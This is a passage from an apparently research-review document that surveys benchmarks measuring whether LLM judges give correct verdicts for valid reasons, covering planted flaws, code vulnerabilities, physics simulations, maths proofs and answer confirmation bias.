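None of the reworded prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot make up for a gap in ability, but they tested this on only one model. They also suggest that the cause may be that Opus 4.7 decides for itself how much to think. It used an average of 549 tokens (words or pieces of words) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left each model's thinking at its default setting, so a higher setting might have helped.

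Opus 4.7 also ranked much higher when it had written the test. Tang and colleagues used it to generate a second, smaller set with 107 usable pairs. On this set, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh place to third, while GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. A likely explanation is that a model has the same idea of a flaw, such as evasion, when it plants the flaw as when it looks for one. If that is the cause, part of a judge's score measures agreement with the generator about what the flaws look like. Generating the test with a model that isn't among the judges would avoid this problem. A preference for its own prose can't explain the result, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair.

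### What the failure type adds to the score

Tang and colleagues also ranked the judges without requiring the failure type, so that a correct verdict and turn were enough. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.895, so only about 11 of the 210 pairs of judges changed order.

Anyone who wants only to choose the best judge could therefore drop the type requirement and avoid defining seven categories. But a rank correlation doesn't show how often judges find the flaw. If the requirement halved every judge's credits, the judges' order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Tang and colleagues found that the requirement widened the gaps between judges.

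The comparison also doesn't show whether ranking the judges by verdict alone would give the same order, because even the looser rule requires a judge to identify the right turn. The paper includes no verdict-only ranking. Its appendix breaks down all 21 judges' answers for only one pair, about the annual report of the agricultural company Monsanto, where the flaw is an evasive reply in the second turn.

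On that pair, 17 of the 21 judges chose the right conversation, for a verdict accuracy of 81%. Thirteen earned full credit, which is 62% of all judges (the supported-correct rate) and 76% of those with the right verdict (explanation recovery). The other four with the right verdict got no credit because they named the wrong turn. One pair isn't enough to establish a general rate, but it shows how the three measures can differ.

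It also shows why all three parts have to match together. GPT-5.5 gets a tick for naming turn 2, even though it chose the wrong conversation. The prompt asks for the worst turn in the conversation the judge rejected, so GPT-5.5 picked out turn 2 of the better conversation and matched the number by coincidence.

All 21 judges answered "evasion" for this pair, which is some evidence that the strong judges understood the flaw. gpt-oss-20b, the lowest-rated judge, also earned full credit, but its answer is much weaker evidence because weak judges say "evasion" so often anyway.

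The same judge had a stronger claim to the credit it lost on another pair. A user asks whether certain variables in a machine-learning method are learned, and the assistant replies that it can't tell from the material, although the paper states that they are not. In its analysis, gpt-oss-20b correctly described this mistake and named the right conversation and turn. It received no credit because it labelled the mistake "evasion" instead of "unnecessary refusal".

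Tang and colleagues call that reading defensible. Their full definition of evasion includes hedging on the central claim, and their definition of unnecessary refusal includes hedging on questions the source answers. They suggest that the weakest judges differ from the best more in naming the type of failure than in detecting it. The full criterion therefore probably understates how often weak judges find the flaw, and the version that ignores the type of failure is closer to what explanation recovery is meant to measure.

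### Are the recorded flaws correct?

A judge can also lose credit because the record itself is wrong. To check for this, Tang and colleagues reviewed 120 of the 703 pairs left after they removed the unanimous ones. They found problems in 17, or 14%. In some, the flaw could belong to more than one type. In others, the conversations didn't match the record, for example because the better one also had a flaw. Eleven of the 17 were supposed to be missed clarifications.

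The problems were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest, so Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5%. That may not be enough. According to the main text, the 120 pairs were a random sample. If so, the 583 unreviewed pairs should contain about 80 more bad ones, and removing 34 would leave nearly 50, or more than 7% of the final set. According to the appendix, however, reviewers worked through pairs already suspected of being faulty, in which case the true rate is lower.

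The reviewers also saw the intended answer and every judge's response. This helped them find competing flaws but may have made them more willing to accept the record.

### Detecting an error and locating it

RankJudge guarantees a flaw in every pair, so its main test can't measure false alarms. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, also tested judges on work without a planted flaw. They started with 450 maths solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human annotators had approved every step. In each one, a model rewrote a single step so that it looked plausible but didn't follow from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The rewritten step was between 30% and 90% of the way through, and the other steps stayed the same.

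Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, did two tasks. In the first, they saw a step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and named the first step that didn't follow, or reported none. They also did both tasks with the original steps in place.

| Judge | One step: error detected | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
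|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

On whole solutions, the judges correctly reported an error about nine times in ten but named the right step much less often. If naming the right step counts as identifying the flaw, explanation recovery was about 65% for GPT-4.1, 63% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 72% for o4-mini, so roughly a third of the correct verdicts named the wrong step. Near misses explain only some of these mistakes, since counting answers within one step of the error raises the three figures to between 73% and 76%.

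Many of the misplaced complaints seem to be objections the judges would have raised without the planted error. All three judges found an error in at least 40% of the untouched solutions. A judge that already objects to step 4 of a solution will probably do so again after someone plants an error in step 9. Its verdict is then correct, but not because of the planted error. When judges named the wrong step, it tended to come before the planted error, which fits this account because the prompt asked for the first bad step. Checking whether a judge names the same step in the original and altered solutions would test this directly.

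The best judge depended on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors when checking a single step, but it also rejected almost 30% of the correct steps. It falls from first to last when false alarms are subtracted from detections. On whole solutions, o4-mini was best by either measure. The three models tested date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the gap between detecting an error and locating it is a reason to report both.

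A judge's score also depends on the kind of error planted. In the single-step task, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of the rewrites that altered more of the wording while keeping the topic. The steps it caught also contained more mathematical symbols on average than those it missed. It would score higher on a benchmark made mostly of changed numbers than on one made of faulty arguments in words.

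Missing steps are harder still, and a judge can't identify them by pointing to a line. Mittal and Arike deleted some of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference rating was about 2.2, although it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers, also found that every system struggled with omissions.

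### When the judge finds a different flaw

The main weakness of planted flaws is that the item may contain other, unrecorded flaws. Suppose the notebook solution used the wrong price in line 1, and the person who planted the slip in line 3 didn't notice. A judge that rejects the solution because of the price gives a valid reason but fails the test. If the "sound" version contains the same mistake, a judge that correctly rejects it is marked as raising a false alarm.

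Some of the false alarms in C2-Faith may be true statements that skip part of the argument. The annotators had marked each step as correct and useful, but Mittal and Arike asked whether it followed from the earlier steps with all the necessary information present, so a step like this could pass the first test and fail the second.

Song (2026) faced the problem on a larger scale in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by a language model, and asked other models to review them. The material also contained defects that Song had not planted, and correctly reporting one of these counted as a false positive. This especially lowers the scores of thorough reviewers.

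RankJudge's instructions for human reviewers cover the same risk. When the strongest judges choose the wrong conversation, they usually cite a competing flaw in a reply from the supposedly better one, and the reviewer has to check that reply against the source. Without this check, the benchmark would penalise the most careful judges for finding real flaws.

A recorded flaw can also turn out not to be a flaw. Mahmud inspected the designs that had failed their tests by small margins and found six, out of 120, that were logically equivalent to the correct version. They had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of the bugs that the 12 models had apparently missed.

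One remedy is to recheck every rationale that doesn't match the record and sort the mismatches into real flaws and imaginary ones. Mahmud did something similar for rejected designs. Two models labelled each explanation as naming the real defect, asserting a nonexistent one, or being too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled as asserting a nonexistent defect.

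Researchers can then report how often the judge names the planted flaw and how often it gives any valid reason. Suppose a judge gives 80 correct verdicts on flawed items. It names the planted flaw in 56 cases, another real flaw that justifies the verdict in 12, and an imaginary flaw in the other 12. It therefore found the planted flaw in 70% of these cases and gave a valid reason in 85%. Someone testing whether the judge can catch a particular kind of error needs the first figure, while the second is a better measure of how often it supports correct verdicts with valid reasons.

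### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may not be typical of the mistakes a judge will meet in use. Mahmud had both a real bug and a planted one for 42 hardware designs. Across 504 attempts at each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted one only 9 times. The planted bugs changed a single operator, while the real ones came from models trying to write a correct design, so the surrounding code looked right too.

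*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap between planted and natural errors in a system that answers questions by querying a database. Checks that use a language-model judge held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but the system's overall score held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The system also held back at least a third of the unchanged correct answers, which inflates the first figure, so the two aren't fully comparable. In Xu and Gao's study of failed agent runs, however, GPT-4.1 located a larger share of natural failures than of planted ones.

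Filtering can make a benchmark even less typical. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into scientific papers and then filtered the results in several stages. One stage removed nearly all the implementation errors that GPT-5 had inserted, so the finished benchmark had a different mix of errors from GPT-5's original set.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting each kind of planted error by how often it occurs in a random sample of real papers. That would bring the score closer to a judge's performance in practice, but someone would first have to find the errors in those papers. The proposed shortcut is to use the best AI reviewers to find them, then correct for the kinds of error those reviewers tend to miss. Their miss rates would come from the planted errors, so the correction would be wrong wherever natural errors of the same kind are harder or easier to find than planted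 ones.

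## How often do correct verdicts on code and proofs rest on wrong reasons?

Security vulnerabilities are naturally occurring flaws that are unusually well documented. When developers fix one, they often publish its cause and the lines they changed, so researchers can compare a judge's explanation with the actual cause.

### Software vulnerabilities

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether pieces of real code contained a vulnerability, and why. They found that 36.4% of the correct verdicts rested on hallucinated or irrelevant reasoning.

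The full dataset covers 5,078 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, but this test used 114 examples. GPT-5 wrote the reference explanations from public reports, code changes and developers' discussions. It also rated its confidence in each explanation from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers reviewed those that scored below 4 or contained unresolved conflicts. GPT-5 then compared each model's reasoning with the reference and labelled it a match or a mismatch.

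To check these labels, the researchers read 200 of the mismatches and disagreed with 3%. GPT-5 therefore seldom rejected a good explanation. The researchers did not audit the matches this way, so the check doesn't show how often GPT-5 accepted a bad one.

It also isn't clear which verdicts the 36.4% covers. A model can be correct by judging patched code to be safe, but the scoring excludes the reasoning behind those verdicts. If they are included in the total, the rate on vulnerable code alone is higher. On the other hand, some reasons counted as mismatches may be valid because they point to a second, undocumented flaw.

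The best models also did much worse when their reasoning counted. Lu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real) with recall (the share of real vulnerabilities the model finds). Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored over 60% on verdicts alone but under 50% when the explanation also had to be correct. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code less than 30% of the time.

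The researchers sorted the errors in the 200 mismatches into 12 types, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analyses the wrong part of the code |
| Comprehension | Misreads how data moves, which branches run, what a function does, or how functions interact |
| Logic | Ignores counter-evidence, mistakes a superficial feature for the cause, starts from a false assumption, or contradicts itself |
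| Generation | Invents code that isn't there, builds far-fetched attacks, or pads the answer with repetition |

GPT-5 then applied these labels to the other faulty explanations. Most errors were in comprehension and logic, so "hallucinated" describes the typical failure poorly. One error often led to another. For example, a model that misread which branch of the code would run then lacked evidence for its conclusion.

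### The same vulnerability in rewritten code

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still explain a vulnerability after the code around it changed. They took 100 examples from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of test programs with known vulnerabilities, and removed comments that gave the answer away. They then applied 26 kinds of rewriting, meant to preserve the program's behavior, to the surrounding code without touching the lines that caused the vulnerability. A compiler checked that each new version was valid code, and three models voted on whether it was equivalent to the original.

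The table gives F1 scores that count an answer as correct only if its explanation also matches. In the basic version, the model received only the code and its context. In the guided version, the prompt also named the type of vulnerability to look for.

| Model | Basic, original | Basic, rewritten | Guided, original | Guided, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89 | 72 | 89 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 58 | 87 | 71 |
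| Grok-4 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 23 | 96 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 67 | 47 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 24 | 51 | 58 |
| Average of all ten | 53 | 27 | 62 | 48 |

The average score fell by half with the basic prompt and by about a quarter with the guided one. Some of the drop may be due to memorization rather than fragile reasoning, because the test suite is public and models may have seen the original programs in training. The score also combines verdicts with explanations, so the drop doesn't show which of the two got worse.

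### What DAGVul improved

To improve the explanations, Lu and colleagues developed DAGVul, a training method. It teaches a model to write its analysis as a directed acyclic graph, in which each inference cites only earlier steps.

In their example, a program copies a user's input into a space for 100 characters. It first checks the input for "../" but doesn't check its length. The graph starts with facts from the code, such as the size of the space and the source of the input. From these, the model infers that the check ignores length. The graph ends with the conclusions that input of 100 or more characters without "../" will overflow the space, and that input containing "../" is safe because the program never copies it.

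The model first learns the format from 8,157 examples, about half of them vulnerable and half patched. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for each graph it writes:

*R* = ω₁δ_close + ω₂δ_final

Here δ_close indicates whether every line of reasoning reaches a conclusion, δ_final indicates whether DeepSeek-R1 judges that the conclusion matches the reference, and the two ω terms are weights. This reward depends partly on the explanation, unlike a reward for correct labels alone.

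The researchers tested the method on 114 new examples. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, again with credit only for matching explanations:

| Method | Basic: precision | Basic: recall | Basic: F1 | Guided: precision | Guided: recall | Guided: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 53 | 54 | 54 | 92 | 43 | 59 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 57 | 77 | 66 | 59 | 70 | 64 |
| Graph format, examples only | 73 | 56 | 63 | 81 | 61 | 70 |
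| DAGVul | 92 | 58 | 71 | 82 | 70 | 75 |

DAGVul had the best F1 score with either prompt, and its score with the guided prompt nearly equalled the best result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. But its recall, which in this table is the supported-correct rate on vulnerable code, was no higher than that of a step-by-step prompt, and with the basic prompt it was lower. The percentages imply that the step-by-step prompt found and explained 44 of 57 vulnerabilities but raised 33 false alarms, while DAGVul explained 33 vulnerabilities and raised three false alarms. The training mainly reduced false alarms on patched code.

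*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in five fine-tuned models. Models trained on labels alone scored high when the safe examples were unrelated code, but raised many false alarms when the safe examples were patched versions of the vulnerable code. Adding written reasoning to the training reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed more vulnerabilities. They still misread control flow and invented details about how library functions behave.

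### Simulations that run but give the wrong physics

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested judges on programs that simulate physical processes such as heat transfer and fluid flow. They started with 32 valid programs and planted small defects in a copy of each, such as a reversed sign or an extra term. The faulty programs still run but give physically wrong results. They also made versions of each program with missing or misleading comments and with meaningless variable names, which gave 128 valid and 128 invalid programs.

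The judges first read a script and gave a verdict. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict and justification. Berman and colleagues scored the justification only when the judge had correctly called a script invalid, which left 488 cases across two models with two thinking settings each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given both the valid and invalid code, scored the justifications.

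| Judge | Invalid scripts rejected | Justifications that missed every real defect | Justifications with a false claim about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 120 of 128 | 31% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low thinking | 123 of 128 | 0% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | 124 of 128 | 0% | 3.2% |

The judges rejected almost the same number of invalid scripts, but their explanations differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a supported-correct rate of about 65%, compared with 96% or 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A judge received credit for naming at least one real defect, even if the script had others.

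Reversed signs caused many of the misses. In one script, a reversed sign made the simulation produce invalid numbers after a few steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, ran the code and detected the invalid numbers, but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was identical in the valid version. Gemini 3.7 Flash with high thinking found the reversed sign by reading the code, then ran the simulation to confirm the effect.

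The weaker judge was right about the invalid numbers, and they were a good reason to reject the script, but it was wrong about their cause. Someone deciding whether to trust the simulation could rely on the verdict, but someone using the judge's explanation to repair it would change the wrong line.

To check Gemini 3.1 Pro's scoring, a human expert assessed 20 of the justifications, five from each combination of model and setting, without seeing its answers. The expert agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the judge had named a real defect in 19 cases and on whether it had made a false claim in 18. All three disagreements involved Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the expert was more lenient each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates may therefore be slightly too high, though 20 cases are too few to say by how much.

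The 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is the closest match to the 36.4% for vulnerabilities, since both measure how often a correct verdict came with an explanation that missed the known flaw. The two figures don't suggest a typical rate of about a third, because the 36.4% covers ten models and natural flaws, while the 31% covers one model that could run the code to look for planted flaws. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is newer than any of those ten models, always found at least one defect. But the simulations were short textbook programs, so this result may not extend to larger ones.

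Berman and colleagues ran a separate test that required no written diagnosis. They showed eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) four representations of a physical system: the code, the equations, a description in words and the numerical output. The models had to report whether one was inconsistent with the others, and which. When the code was faulty, they correctly reported an inconsistency on 63% of items, but on 21% of items they named the numerical output as the inconsistent representation. At least a third of the correct verdicts therefore identified the wrong representation. The models also reported an inconsistency on 47% of items that had none, so many of the correct verdicts probably depended little on the planted error.

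### Finding errors in research mathematics

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArxivMathGradingBench, a benchmark of 100 research mathematics papers with 109 known errors. The team found the papers by searching the preprint server arXiv for revision notes that mentioned correcting a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. A judge reads each paper in full and lists where it finds errors, and GPT-5.4 mini compares that list with the corrections the paper's authors made.

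The comparison can be inclusive or strict. Suppose an author has corrected Theorem 1, and the judge objects to Proposition 1.1, which is part of the theorem's proof. Inclusive matching accepts any part of the theorem or its proof, so it gives the judge too much credit if the mistake is actually in Proposition 1.2. Strict matching accepts only "Theorem 1", so it gives the judge too little credit if the proof did fail at Proposition 1.1.

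Neither version checks the judge's reason. According to one author's note, Lemma 5 is wrong because its proof ignored one of two equations that define a set. A judge that named Lemma 5 but gave a different reason would still get credit. The benchmark therefore measures only whether a judge finds the right place, which is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the flaw.

Barkallah and colleagues used the benchmark to test pseudo-formalization, which borrows the structure of computer-checked proofs but keeps ordinary mathematical language. It has three main steps:

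1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that any earlier results it uses are correct.
3. A final check compares the reported errors with the original paper and discards any that the rewriting introduced.

One olympiad solution showed early on that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. The solution later used this to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains both signs. The model caught the error when the two statements appeared together in a single module.

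On ArxivMathGradingBench, pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors than a judge that read the paper directly, and reported fewer errors that matched none of the authors' corrections. The advantage was larger with strict matching, which the researchers tested on 35 of the papers. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after combining eight runs. The judge in the main tests was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so stronger judges may miss fewer.

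Barkallah and colleagues built a second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, to check whether a judge correctly explains an error as well as locates it. It has 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors that expert referees described in their reports. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found and correctly explained 66% of the errors with pseudo-formalization, compared with 54% when it read the proofs directly. About 77% of its objections were correct with pseudo-formalization, almost the same as with direct reading.

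The difference is about three errors, so it is weak evidence on its own. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which answers matched, so its way of describing errors may have influenced the scores.

These results can't be compared directly with the 36.4% or the 31%, because they give the share of errors that a judge found, not the share of its correct verdicts that had bad explanations. A judge that finds 66% of the errors may have said nothing about the other 34%, so it hasn't necessarily given wrong reasons for them.

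### Wrong proofs that resemble the right one

A judge can also have a good description of a correct proof but fail to check whether the proof it is grading fits that description. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors to produce 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts graded them from 0 to 7. Models then graded the same solutions, given either the problem alone or the problem with a correct solution and a marking scheme.

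The extra material helped on average, but it reduced the accuracy of three models that the researchers describe as small. The table shows how far, on average, these models' grades were from the experts' grades.

| Grader | Average error, problem only | Average error, with solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 points | 3.07 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.77 points | 1.92 points |
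| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 points | 2.23 points |

Ospanov and colleagues examined the six cases in which the extra material had raised these models' grades the most. Experts had given the six proofs 0, 1 or 2 points. The models' average grades for them were between 0.7 and 2.9 without the marking scheme and between 5.6 and 7 with it. Because the researchers chose extreme cases, these grades show how the failure works but not how common it is.

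The wrong proofs used the right theorems and followed the right outline, so they appeared to satisfy the marking scheme. In one case, GPT-5 mini identified that a proof had defined its central graph incorrectly. It still gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem to that graph, although the error made the later steps useless. In another case, it had flagged an inequality as lacking a clear derivation, but when given the marking scheme it labelled the same step "clear and valid".

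The researchers suggest that a marking scheme encourages weaker models to score each item separately, without checking whether an early mistake undermines the rest. One of their examples suggests that larger models can have this problem too, although they state otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the wrong definition in another attempt at the same problem, yet gave full credit for two later steps that depended on it. Its most common grade was 6, while the experts gave 0.

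Having Gemini 3 Pro grade each proof 16 times and taking the most common grade didn't help, because the model usually repeated the same mistake. Its grades were still 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues reduced this error to 0.3 points by having the model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how convincing the defences were. When two grades were equally convincing, the method chose the lower one, which also helped to correct the model's tendency to grade too high.

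These high grades are wrong verdicts, so they don't add to the rate of correct verdicts with bad reasons. But a grader that awards points for mentioning Hall's theorem would also give a sound proof full marks without checking how it used the theorem, and that verdict would be correct. The 31% for simulations doesn't measure how often judges pass sound work without checking it, because Berman and colleagues scored only verdicts on invalid code.

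### Was the judge missing context?

Some wrong explanations may be reasonable given what the judge could see. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests on isolated functions cause such explanations, because the reason code is safe or unsafe is often elsewhere in the program.

In their example, a function receives a message in pieces and joins them. It stores the total length in a variable that can't hold numbers above about 65,000, so a longer message makes the program reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. GPT-4o correctly called the function vulnerable, but the reason it gave was that the function reads 12 characters from each piece without checking that the piece is that long. In the real program, the pieces are always long enough, but the code GPT-4o received didn't show this.

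GPT-4o's objection was therefore wrong about the program but reasonable given the code it saw. The same lack of context can also make a verdict wrong. When GPT-4o saw only the patched function, it warned that a request for memory might fail and cause further errors. In fact, code it didn't see stops the program if that happens.

To reduce these problems, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, along with related code such as the other functions they call. With this context, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy. They present this as evidence that earlier tests had underestimated such models. But their prompts also named the type of vulnerability and marked the lines to examine, so the accuracy may not be due to the context alone.

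Even with context, models still made reasoning errors. When they wrongly rejected patched code, they had failed to notice the patch in only about 9.5% of cases. In most cases, they noticed it but wrongly concluded that it was incomplete.

Missing code is also unlikely to explain most of the 36.4%. Lu and colleagues gave their models the surrounding functions, type definitions and shared variables, and many of the errors came from misreading the code provided. The models may still have lacked some unwritten assumptions, such as the minimum length of the message pieces. Li and colleagues consider such assumptions almost impossible to supply in practice. Missing context explains even less of the 31% for simulations, because each script was self-contained and the judge could run it.

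Rerunning the judge with the missing information on cases where its verdict was correct but its explanation was wrong could separate the two causes. For example, a judge that objected to short message pieces should drop that objection when given the information that the pieces are always long enough. It might then find the real flaw, or it might call the function safe, in which case its original verdict was correct only because of a false assumption.

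## Do judges check the reasoning in front of them, or only the answer?

A judge can grade a solution without following its steps by solving the problem itself and marking the solution correct if the two answers match. This shortcut does well on most tests because a solution's answer and reasoning are usually either both right or both wrong, but it fails when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer.

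In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a set of 1,001 maths solutions that reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. They used it to test large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### Breaking a solution without changing its answer

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, either directly or through a newer benchmark. Sun and colleagues took sound solutions and broke each in one of four ways. The table shows these four changes on the notebook problem, where a sound solution calculates 12 × 4 = 48, notes that the discount applies, and then calculates 48 − 6 = 42 and 50 − 42 = 8.

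| Change | What it does | In the notebook problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removes a fact from the question but leaves the solution alone | The question no longer gives the size of the discount, but the solution still takes off £6 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Puts the steps in random order | The solution starts with 50 − 42 = 8 and works out the 42 afterwards |
| Missing reasoning | Deletes an essential step | The solution jumps from "the discount applies" to 50 − 42 = 8 |
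| Circular reasoning | Replaces the working with claims that assume the answer | "The change is £8 because £8 is the only amount that balances the purchase" |

Each judge graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. A judge that took off a mark for a flaw that didn't exist also got credit, so the score measures a kind of label accuracy rather than whether the judge identified the real flaw.

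Sun and colleagues added two control sets of 861 solutions each. One has sound reasoning and right answers, and the other has faulty reasoning and wrong answers. A judge that only compares answers would score 100% on both controls and 0% on VAIR. The models also solved the 861 underlying problems themselves. If a model does well on the controls and the problems but badly on VAIR, the cause can't be weak maths or grading everything generously.

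Missing premises are a less clean test than the other three changes. A judge that tries to solve a problem with a missing fact will get stuck, so it may notice the flaw without reading the solution.

The judges could also have recognized the wrong-answer controls by their style, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 more controls that imitated the original solutions, and the five models they retested still marked down between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

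### Nine models and 195 people

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems and scored at least 90.5% on each control. On VAIR, their scores ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%.

None of the models relied on the answer alone, since one that did would have scored close to zero, but o1 came fairly near at 25%. The models also marked down between 3% and 10% of the sound solutions, so some of that score may reflect stray deductions rather than detected flaws. Newer models generally did better, and all the models did worse at grading MATH problems than GSM8K ones.

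Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled to spot shuffled steps, and all did poorly at spotting missing steps.

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to 195 American adults, using only problems based on GSM8K. People solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of the wrong-answer solutions and 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. They were about 6 points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems, while the gap for models was as large as 73 points.

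That comparison somewhat overstates how well people judge. Their gap is small partly because they made more mistakes when solving. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so they were more inclined than the models to find fault with any solution. Subtracting these false alarms from the VAIR score leaves people with 58 points. On the same measure, GPT-5 gets at most 48, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gets at least 69 and Claude Fable 5 at least 74, even though the models also faced the harder problems. The best judges seem to be better than untrained people at telling the sound solutions from the flawed ones, and GPT-5 seems to be worse.

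### Is a missing step a flaw?

In one VAIR item, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. The solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25 miles, without showing the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally.

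Many teachers would do the same. People were close to chance on solutions with missing steps, which suggests they didn't agree with the labels either. The grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as a serious error, but none of the six worked examples showed a deduction for a missing step.

Brevity is unlikely to explain all of these misses. When Sun and colleagues tested open-weight models, they used a stricter prompt that told the judge to fail any solution with logical gaps, even if the answer was right. GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-235B still passed about six in ten solutions with a missing step.

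Overlooking shuffled steps is harder to excuse, because one of the worked examples gave a shuffled solution 1 out of 3. GPT-5.4 nevertheless gave full marks to a shuffled solution about a television marathon, writing that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real flaw. That judgment doesn't follow the instructions, though it is defensible as a view about mathematics, since every line in the solution was true and people often state a result before its derivation in ordinary writing.

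It can be debatable whether a circular solution is invalid. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution says, among much invented jargon, that there must be 20 trucks because 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and restated the argument as *t* + 2*t* = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote that equation. But the solution states the same condition in words, and checking that a number meets every condition is a reasonable way to justify it. The VAIR scores therefore depend on both whether judges check the steps and how strict they are about presentation.

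### What the judges wrote

Sun and colleagues think the main problem is *answer confirmation bias*. Once a judge has confirmed the answer, it overlooks flaws in the steps or explains them away. They first looked for this in the judges' reasoning traces, the text a model writes before giving its verdict.

Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled each trace by whether the judge solved the problem independently or went through the solution step by step. It also labelled whether the judge missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or penalised it. Judges solved the problem themselves first on a substantial share of VAIR solutions. They also often missed or excused the flaw, but they made excuses far less often when the answer was wrong. Mittal and Arike noticed similar language in o4-mini, which tended to write that a faulty step "directly follows" when it wrongly accepted the step.

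The labels are rough. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 traces by hand and agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5's labels 73% of the time on how the judge worked and 75% of the time on how it treated the flaw. Their published counts give a kappa of about 0.45 for the labels on how the judge worked.

A bigger problem is that the instructions to Claude Haiku 5.5 defined independent solving as working out the answer, matching it, and then glossing over the student's steps. The label therefore includes part of what the researchers wanted to test, which was whether judges that solve the problem first then neglect the reasoning. The researchers also had only summaries of the closed models' traces, and a trace may not faithfully show how a model reached its verdict.

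### Looking for validity inside the model

For this reason, Sun and colleagues also looked inside four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another.

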